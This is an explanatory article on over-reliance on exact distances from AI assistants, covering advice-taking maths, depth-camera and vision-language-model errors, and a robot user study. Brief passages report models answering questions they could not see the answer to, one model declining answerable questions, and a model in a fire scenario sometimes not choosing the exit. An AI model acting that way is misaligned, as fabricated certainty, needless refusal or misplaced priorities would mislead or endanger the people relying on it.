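# Over-reliance on precise numbers from AI assistants under time pressure

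## What it means to rely too much on an exact number

A firefighter searching a damaged building asks an AI assistant how far away a victim is and hears "3.02 metres". The figure may come from a depth camera, which measures the distance to surfaces, or from a model that estimates distance from an ordinary image. The firefighter has a second or two to decide how to use it. Over-reliance on precise numbers means acting as though every digit were reliable when the assistant's errors are large enough that the victim could be anywhere between two and four metres away. Psychologists have studied closely related problems as "advice-taking" since at least the 1990s, and a separate literature covers the use and misuse of automation. One experiment has put people in a position similar to the firefighter's, with a robot that reports distances.

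Precision is how finely a number is stated, and accuracy is how close it is to the true value. An assistant that says a victim is "3.02 metres" away is more precise than one that says "about 3 metres", but if the true distance is 3.4 metres, both are wrong by almost the same amount. If the true distance is 6 metres, "3.02 metres" is wrong by almost 3 metres, while the vaguer answer "more than five metres" is correct. A computer can easily produce extra decimals, so they are poor evidence of careful measurement.

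The firefighter has also received a point estimate, a single figure with no range around it. It does not include the spread of the errors, which statisticians usually express as a standard deviation (SD). If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of estimates fall within one SD of the truth. A listener who hears only "3.02" has little but the digits to guess the SD from, and a figure given to the centimetre suggests errors of a few centimetres.

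Trust is also different from reliance. Trust is the user's expectation that the system will serve the goal. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and separates it from reliance, which is whether people act on the advice. A firefighter who has little trust in the assistant may still act on its figure because there is no time to get a better one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure the use of AI advice, allows for this case of low trust and forced reliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak substitute for a record of what people did with the number.

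Calibration is how closely trust, or stated confidence, matches actual accuracy. Trust is static when it stays the same even though the system's reliability changes or its errors become visible. If the assistant's third reading of the day plainly referred to the wrong doorway, and the firefighter still trusts the tenth reading as much as the first, that trust is static. Static trust can also be low, as when a veteran continues to disbelieve a system long after its makers have fixed it.

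Over-reliance is giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, including following it when it is wrong. Relying heavily on an accurate instrument is therefore not over-reliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) classify over-reliance as a behaviour, usually unintended. They list among its possible causes automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own correct judgment or other evidence. Over-reliance can also arise without this bias, since they also name saving time and reducing workload as reasons people rely on a system.

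### Measuring how far a number moves someone

The standard laboratory method has three steps. A participant makes a first estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. Psychologists call the arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge, and they compute from it the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

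Suppose the firefighter first guesses 4 metres, is told 3 metres (rounded here for simplicity), and settles on 3.2 metres. The advice was 1 metre below the first guess and the firefighter moved 0.8 metres towards it, so the weight is 0.8. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change the user's estimate, 0.5 means the user moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means the user adopted the advised figure.

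The fraction has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, and small changes can shift it a lot when the two are close. For example, someone who guesses 3.1, hears 3.02 and rounds to 3.0 gets a weight of 1.25. Researchers usually trim scores to the range from 0 to 1. In one experiment in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) set the lower limit at −1 instead of 0 because they wanted to know whether people use worthless advice. Trimming at 0 would have made the average use of such advice look larger than it was.

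Most results from this method are evidence against over-reliance. In the same experiment, 83 German students estimated the yearly rainfall of Asian cities from imperfect measurements, then saw the estimate of a simulated colleague who had as much information as they did over the whole session. The best average weight on the colleague's estimate was 0.5, and the students gave it 0.45. When only the colleague had measurements, the right weight was 1, but the students gave 0.89, so they still relied slightly on their own uninformed guesses. The average weights for AI advice are no higher. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), in which participants revised numerical forecasts, reports mean weights of 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. These figures exclude cases with a very small gap between forecast and advice.

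Averages hide how much people differ. Schultze and Chen list as a robust finding that the weights people give to advice cluster at 0, one half and 1, so a mean of 0.4 is compatible with a sizeable minority who adopt the advised figure unchanged. In addition, in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A firefighter who asks a machine for a distance in the middle of a search may never form an estimate of their own, and then has nothing to weigh the number against. The number may also act as an anchor, pulling any later estimate towards it. The laboratory procedure therefore probably makes people more independent than they would be in the field, though these experiments cannot show this.

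### How much weight the number deserves

To call a weight excessive one needs to know the right weight. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive it for the simplest case, in which both estimates are unbiased (neither runs systematically high or low), their errors are independent of each other, and the errors follow a bell curve. Write w for the weight on the assistant's figure. The final estimate is then (1 − w) times the user's estimate plus w times the assistant's. Variance is the square of the SD, and the variances of independent errors add, so:

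variance of the final error = (1 − w)² × user's variance + w² × assistant's variance

This quantity is smallest when

w = user's variance / (user's variance + assistant's variance)

The less reliable the user's own estimate is, the more weight the assistant's estimate should get. If the two have equal error variances, each gets a weight of one half. In Bednarik and Schultze's example, the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, so the advisor's estimate gets a weight of 0.75. As long as neither variance is zero or infinite, both estimates should get some weight.

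Suppose the firefighter's estimates of distance by eye have an SD of 1 metre and the assistant's have an SD of 0.5 metres. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so the best weight on the assistant's estimate is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.2 and an SD of about 0.45 metres, which is lower than either source's alone. The firefighter who moved from 4 metres to 3.2 gave the advice exactly the weight its accuracy warranted.

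A second firefighter takes the digits at face value and assumes that the assistant's SD is 0.1 metres. The formula then gives the assistant's estimate a weight of 1 / 1.01, or 0.99. The assistant is no more accurate than before, so the true error of the final estimate is now about 0.50 metres. Misjudging the assistant's variance by a factor of 25 has added five centimetres to the error.

The table extends the calculation to other weights and to a much worse assistant, with an SD of 2 metres. The user's SD remains 1 metre.

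| Weight on the assistant's figure | Final error (SD) if the assistant's SD is 0.5 m | Final error (SD) if the assistant's SD is 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.2 | 0.81 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.4 | 0.63 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.8 | 0.45 m | 1.61 m |
| 0.99 | 0.50 m | 1.98 m |

With the good assistant, giving its number too little weight is worse than giving it too much. A user who gives it a weight of 0.4, close to the averages in the experiments, ends up with a larger error than one who accepts the number in full. The reverse is true with the poor assistant, where the best weight is 0.2 and near-total acceptance produces more than twice the error of that weight.

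Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue for judging reliance by how much a mistaken level of it worsens the outcome. In their limiting case, neither the person nor the AI is informative, so any level of reliance does about equally badly and the distance from an ideal level doesn't matter. The harm also depends on the task. A difference of five centimetres is irrelevant to someone walking towards a victim but could matter a good deal to someone guiding a cutting tool.

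### When the number is grossly wrong

The formula assumes that errors scatter around the true value, but some don't. If the assistant has measured the distance to a door frame in front of the victim, for example, its figure may be accurate to the centimetre for the door frame but wrong for the victim.

Suppose the victim is 6 metres away, the firefighter's first guess is 5.5, and the assistant reports 3.02. Without the advice, the firefighter would be wrong by half a metre. With a weight of 0.8 on the assistant's number, the final estimate is about 3.5 metres, wrong by 2.5. With a weight of 0.99, it is about 3.0, wrong by 3. Trusting the extra digits adds half a metre of error, but most of the error is already there at 0.8, the weight that was ideal for the earlier readings. This reading deserved a weight of nearly zero, and no fixed weight can be right for both it and the ordinary readings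 before it. A glance that showed the door frame would have saved the firefighter from the error.

If the user's SD is 1 metre and the assistant's is 0.5, their estimates should typically differ by about 1.1 metres, and a gap of 2.5 metres or more should occur roughly one time in forty. A gap that rare is reason enough to look again. But someone who thinks the assistant is accurate to ten centimetres can blame their own eyes instead. Exact figures tend to persuade more than round ones, and their worst harm may be that they make a second look seem unnecessary. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no experiment cited so far tests it.

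Even unaided, people have some protection against gross errors, since Schultze and Chen include among their robust findings that advice very far from the first estimate gets little weight. But Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found that this protection has limits. They asked people to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds and showed them advice labelled as either the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In their third experiment, half of the advice was correct and half was 100% too high. The doubled figures lowered the weight participants gave the algorithm by only a little over 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight they gave the average guess by 0.11, though the drop also varied with the difficulty of the picture. Participants were still far from discarding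 a number twice the true one. However, a crowd is hard to count at a glance, so the result is weaker evidence about errors that a glance would expose.

Guo and colleagues split the loss from poor use of advice into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Their framework deals with a choice between two recommendations and would need adapting for blended estimates, but the door frame is still a clear example of discrimination loss. A firefighter could accept the right share of the assistant's readings over a year and still accept the one that was most important to reject.

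### Why yes/no measures fit distances poorly

Most current studies define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and found an over-reliance score of this type in 13 of the 22 studies they reviewed. A newer approach also measures whether people whose first answer was correct kept it after receiving wrong advice. Another tries to measure how far the technology dominates the person, for good or ill. Researchers developed all three approaches around tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have tested their measures mostly on accept-or-reject decisions.

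A distance has no such natural line between correct and incorrect. Almost every reading is off by something, so the researcher must choose a tolerance, and that choice can decide the result. If "correct" means within 10 centimetres, about 84% of the readings from the assistant with an SD of 0.5 metres are incorrect, and a user who adopts them all looks very over-reliant. If it means within 1 metre, fewer than 5% are incorrect and the same user looks sensible. It is also unclear how to score the firefighter who moved from 4 metres to 3.2, who neither accepted nor rejected the advice.

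In yes/no tasks, the person and the machine often give the same answer at the outset, and the final answer then reveals almost nothing about reliance. In a pilot with ten students for the experiment in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, so the researchers showed advice only when it disagreed with the participant's answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which also uses two-way predictions, recovers some of the lost detail by asking for confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. With numerical estimates, exact matches are rare (there were 4 in all of Schultze and Chen's rainfall experiment), so nearly every trial yields some information about reliance.

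Guo and colleagues object to the accept-or-reject definition for two other reasons. It treats following the AI in a near toss-up as the same fault as following it when the person's own judgment was far more likely to be right. It can also produce contradictory diagnoses. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet researchers using this definition often find that most of the team's loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much.

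Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that, of the common measures, only weight of advice extends to numerical estimates. By itself, it measures how much a user relied on the advice, but not whether that was too much. To judge that, an experimenter needs to know the spread of the user's errors and of the assistant's, and, for gross errors, whether the user checked. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend planting errors in controlled studies and recording whether people verify what they are told. For a spoken distance, that would mean logging whether the firefighter looked up before moving.

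## How an assistant arrives at an exact distance

An assistant can arrive at a statement such as "The victim is 3.02 metres away" by two routes. In the measured route, a depth camera measures distances in the scene and a language model puts one of the readings into a sentence. In the inferred route, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, estimates the distance from an ordinary picture, without a reading from any instrument. The two routes can produce identical wording but different errors. A measured figure is usually good to a few centimetres and occasionally wrong by metres, whereas an inferred one may be off by a quarter or more in ordinary scenes.

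### From a depth camera to a sentence

*Ground-Truth Depth in Vision Language Models* (Gutierrez Maquilon, Hueber and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example of the measured route. A small ground robot carried an Orbbec depth camera into an office and sent its pictures and depth readings to a desktop computer. There, the object-detection program YOLOv8x drew a box around each object it recognised, and the application added a distance to the box's label. When the user said "report" and asked a question, the system passed a snapshot with these labels to the vision language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The user heard the model's reply through headphones. The model read the distance from the label and did not measure it.

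The ranging itself is the first place for error. A stereo depth camera takes two pictures at once through lenses a few centimetres apart and finds how far each point shifts sideways between them:

distance = focal length × separation of the lenses / shift

Near points shift a lot and far points only slightly. With lenses 5 cm apart and a focal length of 640 pixels, a point 3 metres away shifts by 10.7 pixels. If the matching software misjudges that shift by a tenth of a pixel, the distance is off by about 3 cm. At 6 metres the same slip costs about 11 cm, because the error grows with the square of the distance. So the last digit of "3.02" is already doubtful in good light with nothing in the way. (Other depth cameras time the return of a pulse of light, and their errors follow other rules.)

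Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pumpire*, tested a widely used stereo camera, the RealSense D435. They placed two small markers in each of 100 indoor and outdoor scenes, measured the distance between them with a tape measure, and compared it with the distance computed from the camera's readings. In 76 scenes the average error was 2.6 cm, or 3.8%. In the other 24 it was 4.05 metres, and the average relative error was above 800%. The usual causes of such errors are glass, reflective surfaces, thin objects and object edges.

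Chen and colleagues picked the hard scenes by how much the sensor's readings varied between frames, which accounts for some of that contrast. The distance between two markers also differs somewhat from the camera-to-victim distance that a firefighter wants. But even in the hard scenes, about 28% of the readings were within roughly a tenth of the true distance, so one accurate reading in a difficult place is weak evidence that the next will be accurate. The variation can also serve as a warning. A program that collects readings for a second or two can detect that they jump about, but one that answers from a single snapshot, as the Orbbec prototype does, has no other readings to compare.

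Software that estimates depth from an ordinary picture has nearly the opposite strengths. The table gives average errors from the same 100 scenes.

| Source of the distance | 76 normal scenes | 24 hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| D435 depth camera | 0.026 m | 4.05 m |
| Metric3D v2, from one picture | 0.073 m | 1.13 m |
| Depth Pro, from one picture | 0.135 m | 0.17 m |
| Lingbot-Depth, from a picture plus the camera's readings | 0.022 m | 1.05 m |

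Depth Pro and Lingbot-Depth are specialised depth models, not VLMs. Depth Pro is five times worse than the sensor in easy scenes and more than twenty times better in hard ones. Lingbot-Depth improves on the sensor in both, though it reproduces some of the sensor's failures. An assistant that ran a picture-based model alongside the sensor could at least flag a reading when the two results differed by metres.

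Smoke is another problem for the firefighter. It scatters the infrared light that many depth cameras rely on, so the camera may measure the distance to the smoke or give no reading. Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues used virtual smoke, shown in the headset, while their camera worked in clear air. Their experiment therefore can't show how the prototype would perform in a real fire.

Next, the software has to reduce the depth readings in a box to one distance, but a box around a person nearly always includes some background. Suppose the person is 3 metres away, the wall behind is at 5 metres, and the person fills 60% of the box. The average reading is 3.8 metres, where there is nothing. The median is 3 metres, which is right. But if the person fills only 45% of the box, as someone lying diagonally across it might, the median becomes 5 metres and the assistant reports the distance to the wall.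 Using the reading at the centre of the box fails when the centre falls in the gap between an arm and the body. The label would show two decimals in every case and might give no sign of the error.

### When the reading is right and the answer is wrong

An accurate distance reading can belong to the wrong object. A detector that finds a "person" may have found another firefighter, and "How far is the chair?" has no single answer in a room with six chairs. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) tested small VLMs of the Qwen3.5 family on comparing distances between objects, where random choice would score 25%. Accuracy was 39.1% without tools, 67.4% with a measuring tool and an automatic detector to locate the objects, and 92.1% with the true object positions supplied. Most of the error that remained when using the detector therefore came from locating the objects.

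The listener may also misunderstand where the distance starts. The prototype measured all distances from the robot's camera, while the users stood outside the closed office. This suited the task set by Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues, which asked for distances from the robot. But a firefighter who hears only that the victim is "3.02 metres away" may well take it as the distance from where they are standing. If the robot is 4 metres ahead of the firefighter and the victim is straight beyond it, the victim is actually 7.02 metres away, and the walk could be longer if it goes round a corner. Adding "from the robot" to the answer might prevent this error, which a better sensor would not fix.

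Replies from the prototype also took about 30 seconds, because the VLM was running on a single desktop graphics card. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time. If it were heading straight for a victim 3.02 metres away when it took the snapshot, it would reach the victim after 6 seconds, and the user would hear the distance 24 seconds later. The wait didn't make the figures out of date in the experiment, because the targets stayed at fixed distances, but it would in a moving search.

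Faster hardware will shorten the wait, but the sentence will still take about two seconds to say, and the same robot moves another metre in that time. At that speed, the whole process would have to finish within a fiftieth of a second for the last digit of "3.02" to still be correct.

### Metres from a flat picture

A single picture doesn't determine the scale of what it shows, which is the first difficulty in inferring a distance from it. A person 1.8 metres tall at 6 metres fills the same height in the frame as a child of 0.9 metres at 3 metres. A model therefore has to rely on the usual sizes of things, and if it assumes a height that is 10% too large, its distance will be 10% too large as well. People have the same problem with photographs. Usual sizes are a poor guide when a victim is crouching or half covered by rubble.

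Models also learn shortcuts. In most photographs the ground rises towards the horizon, so things higher in the frame tend to be farther away. *Why Far Looks Up*, a 2026 analysis of the internal representations of several model families, found that VLMs confuse height in the picture with distance. This suggests that a victim on a landing or a table would seem farther away than one on the floor at the same distance, though the study didn't test such scenes.

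*CueClash* (2026) tested how much such shortcuts reduce newer models' accuracy, using 600 questions about how objects are arranged in space. GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the flat-picture cue agreed with the true arrangement, but only 61% when the cue was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 94% to 69%. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason step by step hardly changed the result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.5% when given the objects' coordinates on the ground instead of a picture. The questions were about spatial relations rather than distances in metres, but the results are consistent with the tool experiment with the Qwen models. Both suggest that language models are fairly good with spatial numbers once they have them, but weaker at extracting those numbers from a picture.

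### Where the digits come from

Neither route calculates how many decimals are justified. In the measured route, a programmer chooses the format. The camera's software may hold a value of 3.0178, which an instruction to print two decimals turns into "3.02". The same instruction prints two decimals even when the camera has measured the wall instead of the target. One of the prototype's replies put a person "approximately 2.93m" away, but the "approximately" wasn't based on an error estimate, because the label gave the VLM only a single distance.

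Those decimals carry little information. If an assistant's errors have an SD of 0.5 metres, rounding every answer to the nearest 10 cm increases that SD by less than a millimetre. Deleting the second decimal, or replacing it with a random digit, would not noticeably worsen the estimate of the victim's position.

When a distance is inferred, a language model writes the number as it writes any other text, by choosing likely continuations, and the prompt strongly affects which continuations are likely. *ROOT* (2024), an early system for describing indoor scenes, found that most models hesitated to give distances. After it added an instruction to answer in metres, "for example: 2.1m", all but one of the models gave figures. The instruction contained a decimal place before the models had processed any picture. Another common test prompt gives "1 meter" as its sample answer. Developers can prompt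 or train a model to answer more coarsely, but the precision of its answers has no built-in connection with their accuracy.

*Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) shows that the distances vision-language models (VLMs) give can depend only loosely on the picture. Bhat and Yamasaki asked VLMs for the distance between two objects, using 176 pairs, indoors and on streets, each seen from several viewpoints, for 1,308 questions in all. The most common value made up 40% of the answers from Qwen2-VL-7B and 56% of those from LLaVA-1.6, compared with 1% for ZoeDepth, a model built only to estimate depth.

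Rounding may explain part of that contrast, since ZoeDepth outputs a continuous quantity while a VLM writes a short string of digits, but it can't explain most of it. Qwen2-VL's answers were as varied as if it had used about seven values equally often, for distances that ranged from across a room to many metres down a road. Its average error was 6.4 metres, against 4.6 for ZoeDepth, and most of the error came from the street scenes.

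The answers also stayed the same as the viewpoint changed. Correct answers would too, since the distance between two objects doesn't depend on where the camera stands, but these were often wrong. A firefighter who asked twice from different corners of the room and heard the same figure would naturally take it as confirmation, but with a model of this kind the repetition is almost no evidence that the figure is right. Bhat and Yamasaki tested fairly small open models that newer ones have since overtaken, and how far the largest current models share the fault is an open question.

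Some answers that look like measurements are plausible guesses based on the words of the question. For example, someone who has never seen a bedroom could reasonably guess that the bed is about 2 metres from the wardrobe. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* also asked its models for absolute distances and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 for an answer within 5% of the true distance and 0 for an answer off by half or more. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 0.46 with the pictures and 0.29 without them.

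An older result bears on whether a model's internal probabilities could reveal its error. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict the colour of a marble drawn blindly from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, where 50.2% was correct. They also found that how often a number occurs in training text affects the probabilities. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the finding can't be read as a description of current systems.

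### What tests of VLMs find

General-purpose vision-language models (VLMs) were still poor at estimating metric distance in 2025. *SD-VLM* (2025) reports that 14.9% of GPT-4o's estimates of direct distance were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, as were 9.4% of Gemini-2's. Instruments are still much more accurate outdoors. *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments* (2026) compared a laser scanner linked to a VLM with a method that uses visual cues, testing four kinds of object at four distances. Among measurements that the system accepted as valid, the average error was 0.20 metres with the scanner and 2.05 metres without it.

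A weak model is still unreliable when asked for a rough category instead of a distance in metres. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) gave three small open models 1,243 pictures from a mobile robot and asked them to rate each picture at one of four danger levels, based on how close people were. The models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.25 for random labels. InternVL3.5-4B and SmolVLM2-2.2B recognised fewer than 7% of the scenes in which someone was dangerously close. Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised about 40%, and 79% with one prompt, but it also raised many false alarms.

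Rudas and Kuzmenko also had the models draw a box around the person concerned. The boxes overlapped the real person about as well when the model got the danger level wrong as when it got it right, so a correct answer did not indicate that the model had located the right person. The researchers also asked for a distance but did not score it. The models had two to four billion parameters, so the results are better evidence of what a robot can run on board than of what the best systems can do.

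Larger models have had trouble with simpler spatial judgments as well. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, showed models five frames from a walk and asked which way the camera had turned. GPT-5 answered correctly 64% of the time, and many of the models tended to answer "right" whatever the frames showed. In a written fire scenario with a distracting mention of important documents, Gemini-2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67% of runs, while its predecessor, Gemini-2.0 Flash, chose it every time. That failure is more about priorities than spatial judgment, but it means users can't assume an update has made an assistant safer.

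The newest test of metric distance is also the most favourable to the models. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed 23 VLMs in scanned real rooms and let them move from a starting view to other views before answering questions about distances and directions. On absolute distance, scored by the same rule as the Qwen3.5 test but in per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54 and GPT-6.1 Sol 52.6. People who answered from well-chosen views scored 65. A model whose every answer was off by a quarter, or 75 cm at 3 metres, would score roughly in the mid-fifties, though real scores combine answers that are close with others that are far off.

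The system told the models how far they had moved between views, information that the people didn't have and a single photograph can't give. A known movement lets a model calculate distance, much as the known separation between its lenses lets a stereo camera do so. When Liu and colleagues supplied the ideal sequence of views, the two models scored 86 and 90 overall on the spatial tasks, slightly above the people's 82.5, so for the strongest models much of the remaining difficulty lies in collecting and retaining the right views.

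Liu and colleagues also made some questions unanswerable by removing every view of the object in question, and they allowed the reply "cannot determine". Claude Opus 5.5 gave an answer to every one of these questions. GPT-6.1 Sol declined a third of them and GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84%, but Terra also declined about two in five of the questions that did have an answer. A firefighter using Opus, the most accurate of these models, would get an answer even about a victim the model had never had in view.

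## An experiment with a robot that reports distances

Tests of cameras and models can measure the error in a stated distance, but not how people use that distance. Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues, who built the prototype assistant described in the previous section, also tested it with people. Their study, made public in February 2026, found that a VLM that receives measured distances helped participants judge a scene better than video alone or the same VLM without the measurements. The published averages also suggest that participants adopted the assistant's distance figure for the victim almost unchanged, including its error of about 25 centimetres.

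Sixteen people aged 21 to 66 took part, one at a time. Six reported some familiarity with emergency response, but that category included firefighters, volunteer paramedics and people who had attended a first-aid course, so very few may have been working responders.

Each participant stayed outside a closed office and wore a headset that showed live video from the robot inside. Software added virtual toxic smoke to the video. A manikin represented a victim who was losing consciousness and couldn't walk. Participants had to say how far the manikin and a window handle were from the robot's camera. The true distances were 3.22 metres to the manikin and 4.45 metres to the handle.

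Everyone first judged the two distances from the video alone and filled in questionnaires. They then judged the same distances with an assistant's help. Even-numbered participants could question the VLM, which received the robot's pictures but no depth data. Odd-numbered participants used the same VLM with the measured distances attached to the objects in the picture. Alternating should have produced two groups of eight, but the statistical tests list nine people without depth data and seven with it.

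### The estimates became much better

The table gives the results for the group that had depth data. The last two columns are calculated from the published means and SDs, and the final one also relies on the assumption that the estimates follow a bell curve.

| Target and condition | Mean estimate | SD | Error of the mean | Typical error | Share within 10 cm of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
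| Manikin (3.22 m), video only | 2.64 m | 0.94 m | 0.58 m | 1.10 m | 7% |
| Manikin, VLM with depth data | 2.97 m | 0.12 m | 0.25 m | 0.28 m | 10% |
| Window handle (4.45 m), video only | 4.56 m | 2.29 m | 0.11 m | 2.29 m | 3% |
| Window handle, VLM with depth data | 4.37 m | 0.24 m | 0.08 m | 0.25 m | 31% |

The fourth column shows the error of the group's average answer, although Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues call it the absolute error. Guesses that are too high cancel those that are too low, so this error can be small even when most of the group is far off. It fell by only 3 centimetres for the window estimates, from 0.11 metres to 0.08. But individual guesses from the video had been scattered over several metres, and a rescue team usually gets one person's guess rather than the average of seven.

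A better measure of how wrong one person is likely to be combines the error of the mean with the spread:

typical error = √(error of the mean² + SD²)

For the manikin, the typical error is √(0.58² + 0.94²), or 1.10 metres, on video alone and 0.28 metres with depth data. For the window, it falls from 2.29 metres to 0.25. (If the published SDs use the usual correction for small samples, the typical errors are up to about 7% smaller.) The benefit of depth data is therefore a good deal larger than it appears from the researchers' own error figures.

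The researchers had predicted a significant fall in error, but they report no significance test on the distances. However, the variance of the estimates shrank by a factor of about 60 for the manikin and 90 for the window, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance, even with only seven people. It is less certain how bad the unaided guesses were, because one person can dominate such a small group. If six participants had put the window at 3.7 metres and the seventh at 9.75, the mean and SD would have been exactly as published.

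Practice could also have helped, since everyone made the unaided estimates first and the distances stayed the same. The other group, which repeated the task with a VLM that had no depth data, provides a partial check. Its average answers moved slightly away from the truth, from 2.81 metres to 2.56 for the manikin and from 3.88 to 3.75 for the window. Repetition alone evidently doesn't guarantee better answers, so most of the gain in the depth group probably came from the measured distances.

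The comparison favours the assistant in one respect. Participants judged distances through a headset, from a robot's video with smoke drawn over it, and Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues note that people systematically misjudge distances in such displays. A firefighter standing in the same room would probably judge distances better unaided, and so would gain less from the assistant.

### Signs that people adopted the figure

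With the depth data, the estimates for the manikin clustered tightly around 2.97 metres, 25 centimetres short of the true distance. Seven people working independently from a smoky video would be unlikely to agree so closely on the same wrong value, and they did not agree that closely on their first attempt. Most likely, they heard similar figures from the assistant and repeated them. The prototype's reply of "approximately 2.93m", mentioned earlier, fits this explanation.

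The change in spread allows a rough estimate of how much weight people gave the assistant. Suppose each participant's final answer was a blend of their own guess and the assistant's figure, with a weight w on the figure. If everyone heard the same figure, all the remaining disagreement came from their own guesses, and so:

SD of the final answers = (1 − w) × SD of the unaided guesses

For the manikin, 1 − w is 0.12 / 0.94, or 0.13, so w is about 0.87. For the window, w is about 0.90. Both are around twice the average weights of roughly 0.4 in the forecasting experiment described earlier. The true weight was higher if the assistant's figure varied between participants, and lower if practice had already narrowed the participants' own guesses. The calculation also assumes that all seven participants used the same weight. The study did not measure the weight of advice, so these values are inferred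 from group averages.

A weight that high was close to right. The formula for combining two estimates gives the advice a weight of roughly 0.95 when a person's own error is typically 1.10 metres and the assistant's is about 0.25 metres. A participant who repeated the assistant's figure therefore did nearly as well as possible, and most participants would have been less accurate if they had relied on their own impression.

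The task also made it easy to repeat the assistant's number. The researchers asked for a distance and the assistant supplied one, so participants could give a good answer without assessing the scene themselves. Nobody had to use the number to choose a route or decide whether to send someone in, and repeating a number to an experimenter is weaker evidence of reliance than acting on it.

The study can't establish why the manikin estimates were 25 centimetres short. Hiwonder, which makes the robot, also sells the camera, and the product page, *Binocular Depth Camera DaBai 3D Vision Camera SLAM Smart Car ROS Robot*, gives an operating range of 0.2 to 2.5 metres. Both targets were beyond that range. The stated accuracy at 2.5 metres is 1.2%, or 3 centimetres, whereas the manikin estimates were about 8% short. Range can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average estimate for the window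 handle was more accurate even though the handle was farther away. The camera may have measured the distance to a nearer part of the manikin's body than the researchers did.

### Confidence to within ten centimetres

After each condition, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that their answers were within 10 centimetres of the true distances. This is close to asking whether they believed the first decimal place of a distance in metres. The average rating was 3.89 with video alone and 4.57 with depth data.

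Few of the manikin estimates can have been that accurate. If they followed a bell curve with a mean of 2.97 metres and an SD of 0.12, about one in ten would fall between 3.12 and 3.32. Even without that assumption, at most two of the seven could have been in that range, because three estimates of 3.12 or more would make the SD at least 0.13. As the table shows, the assistant cut the typical error for the manikin by three quarters, but the share of estimates within the 10-centimetre margin that participants were asked about probably rose only from about 7% to 10%.

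The ratings don't support calling this overconfidence. A rating of 4.57 on a seven-point scale is only a little above the midpoint, and it isn't a probability. The question also covered the window handle, for which about three in ten estimates would have been close enough.

It is also unclear whether confidence rose at all. The test comparing each person's two ratings gave a p-value of 0.375, so a difference at least this large would often arise by chance if the assistant had no effect. The test statistic also implies that at least two of the seven changed in the opposite direction from the others. The two averages may also describe different people. The baseline average of 3.89 can't cover all sixteen participants, because sixteen whole-number ratings can average 3.88 or 3.94 but not 3.89, and two ratings per person can't average 3.89 either. It does fit a group of nine, the number who went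 on to use the VLM without depth data.

The study has an accuracy problem, and its confidence measure is too coarse to show whether participants noticed it. Asking each participant for a range they were 90% sure contained the true distance would have given a clearer answer.

### Awareness and workload

Participants also rated their awareness of the situation, their workload and other aspects of the system. The table gives the average ratings, with SDs in brackets. All scales run from 1 to 7, and a higher workload score means more effort and strain.

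| Rating | Video only | VLM without depth data | VLM with depth data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 3.70 (1.00) | 4.19 (0.91) | 4.74 (0.88) |
| Workload | 2.56 (1.16) | 3.30 (1.26) | 3.29 (1.74) |
| Confidence in being within 10 cm | 3.89 (2.20) | 4.11 (2.42) | 4.57 (1.90) |
| Usefulness of the system | 4.86 (1.46) | 4.11 (1.54) | 5.00 (0.89) |
| Quality of the voice interaction | 4.21 (0.86) | 4.41 (0.32) | 4.48 (1.12) |

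The clearest change was in awareness. All seven people with depth data rated theirs higher than before (p = 0.016, the lowest value this test can produce with seven people). But the questionnaire measures how aware people feel, not what they know. It covers how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had to give and how well they understood it.

The group without depth data also felt significantly more aware with the assistant (p = 0.035), even though their average distance estimates got slightly worse. A spoken description of a scene may make people feel better informed whether or not it improves their judgment of distance. With nine people and two targets, this is only a hint, but it matters for the firefighter, who can't tell from feeling more aware whether their estimates are more accurate.

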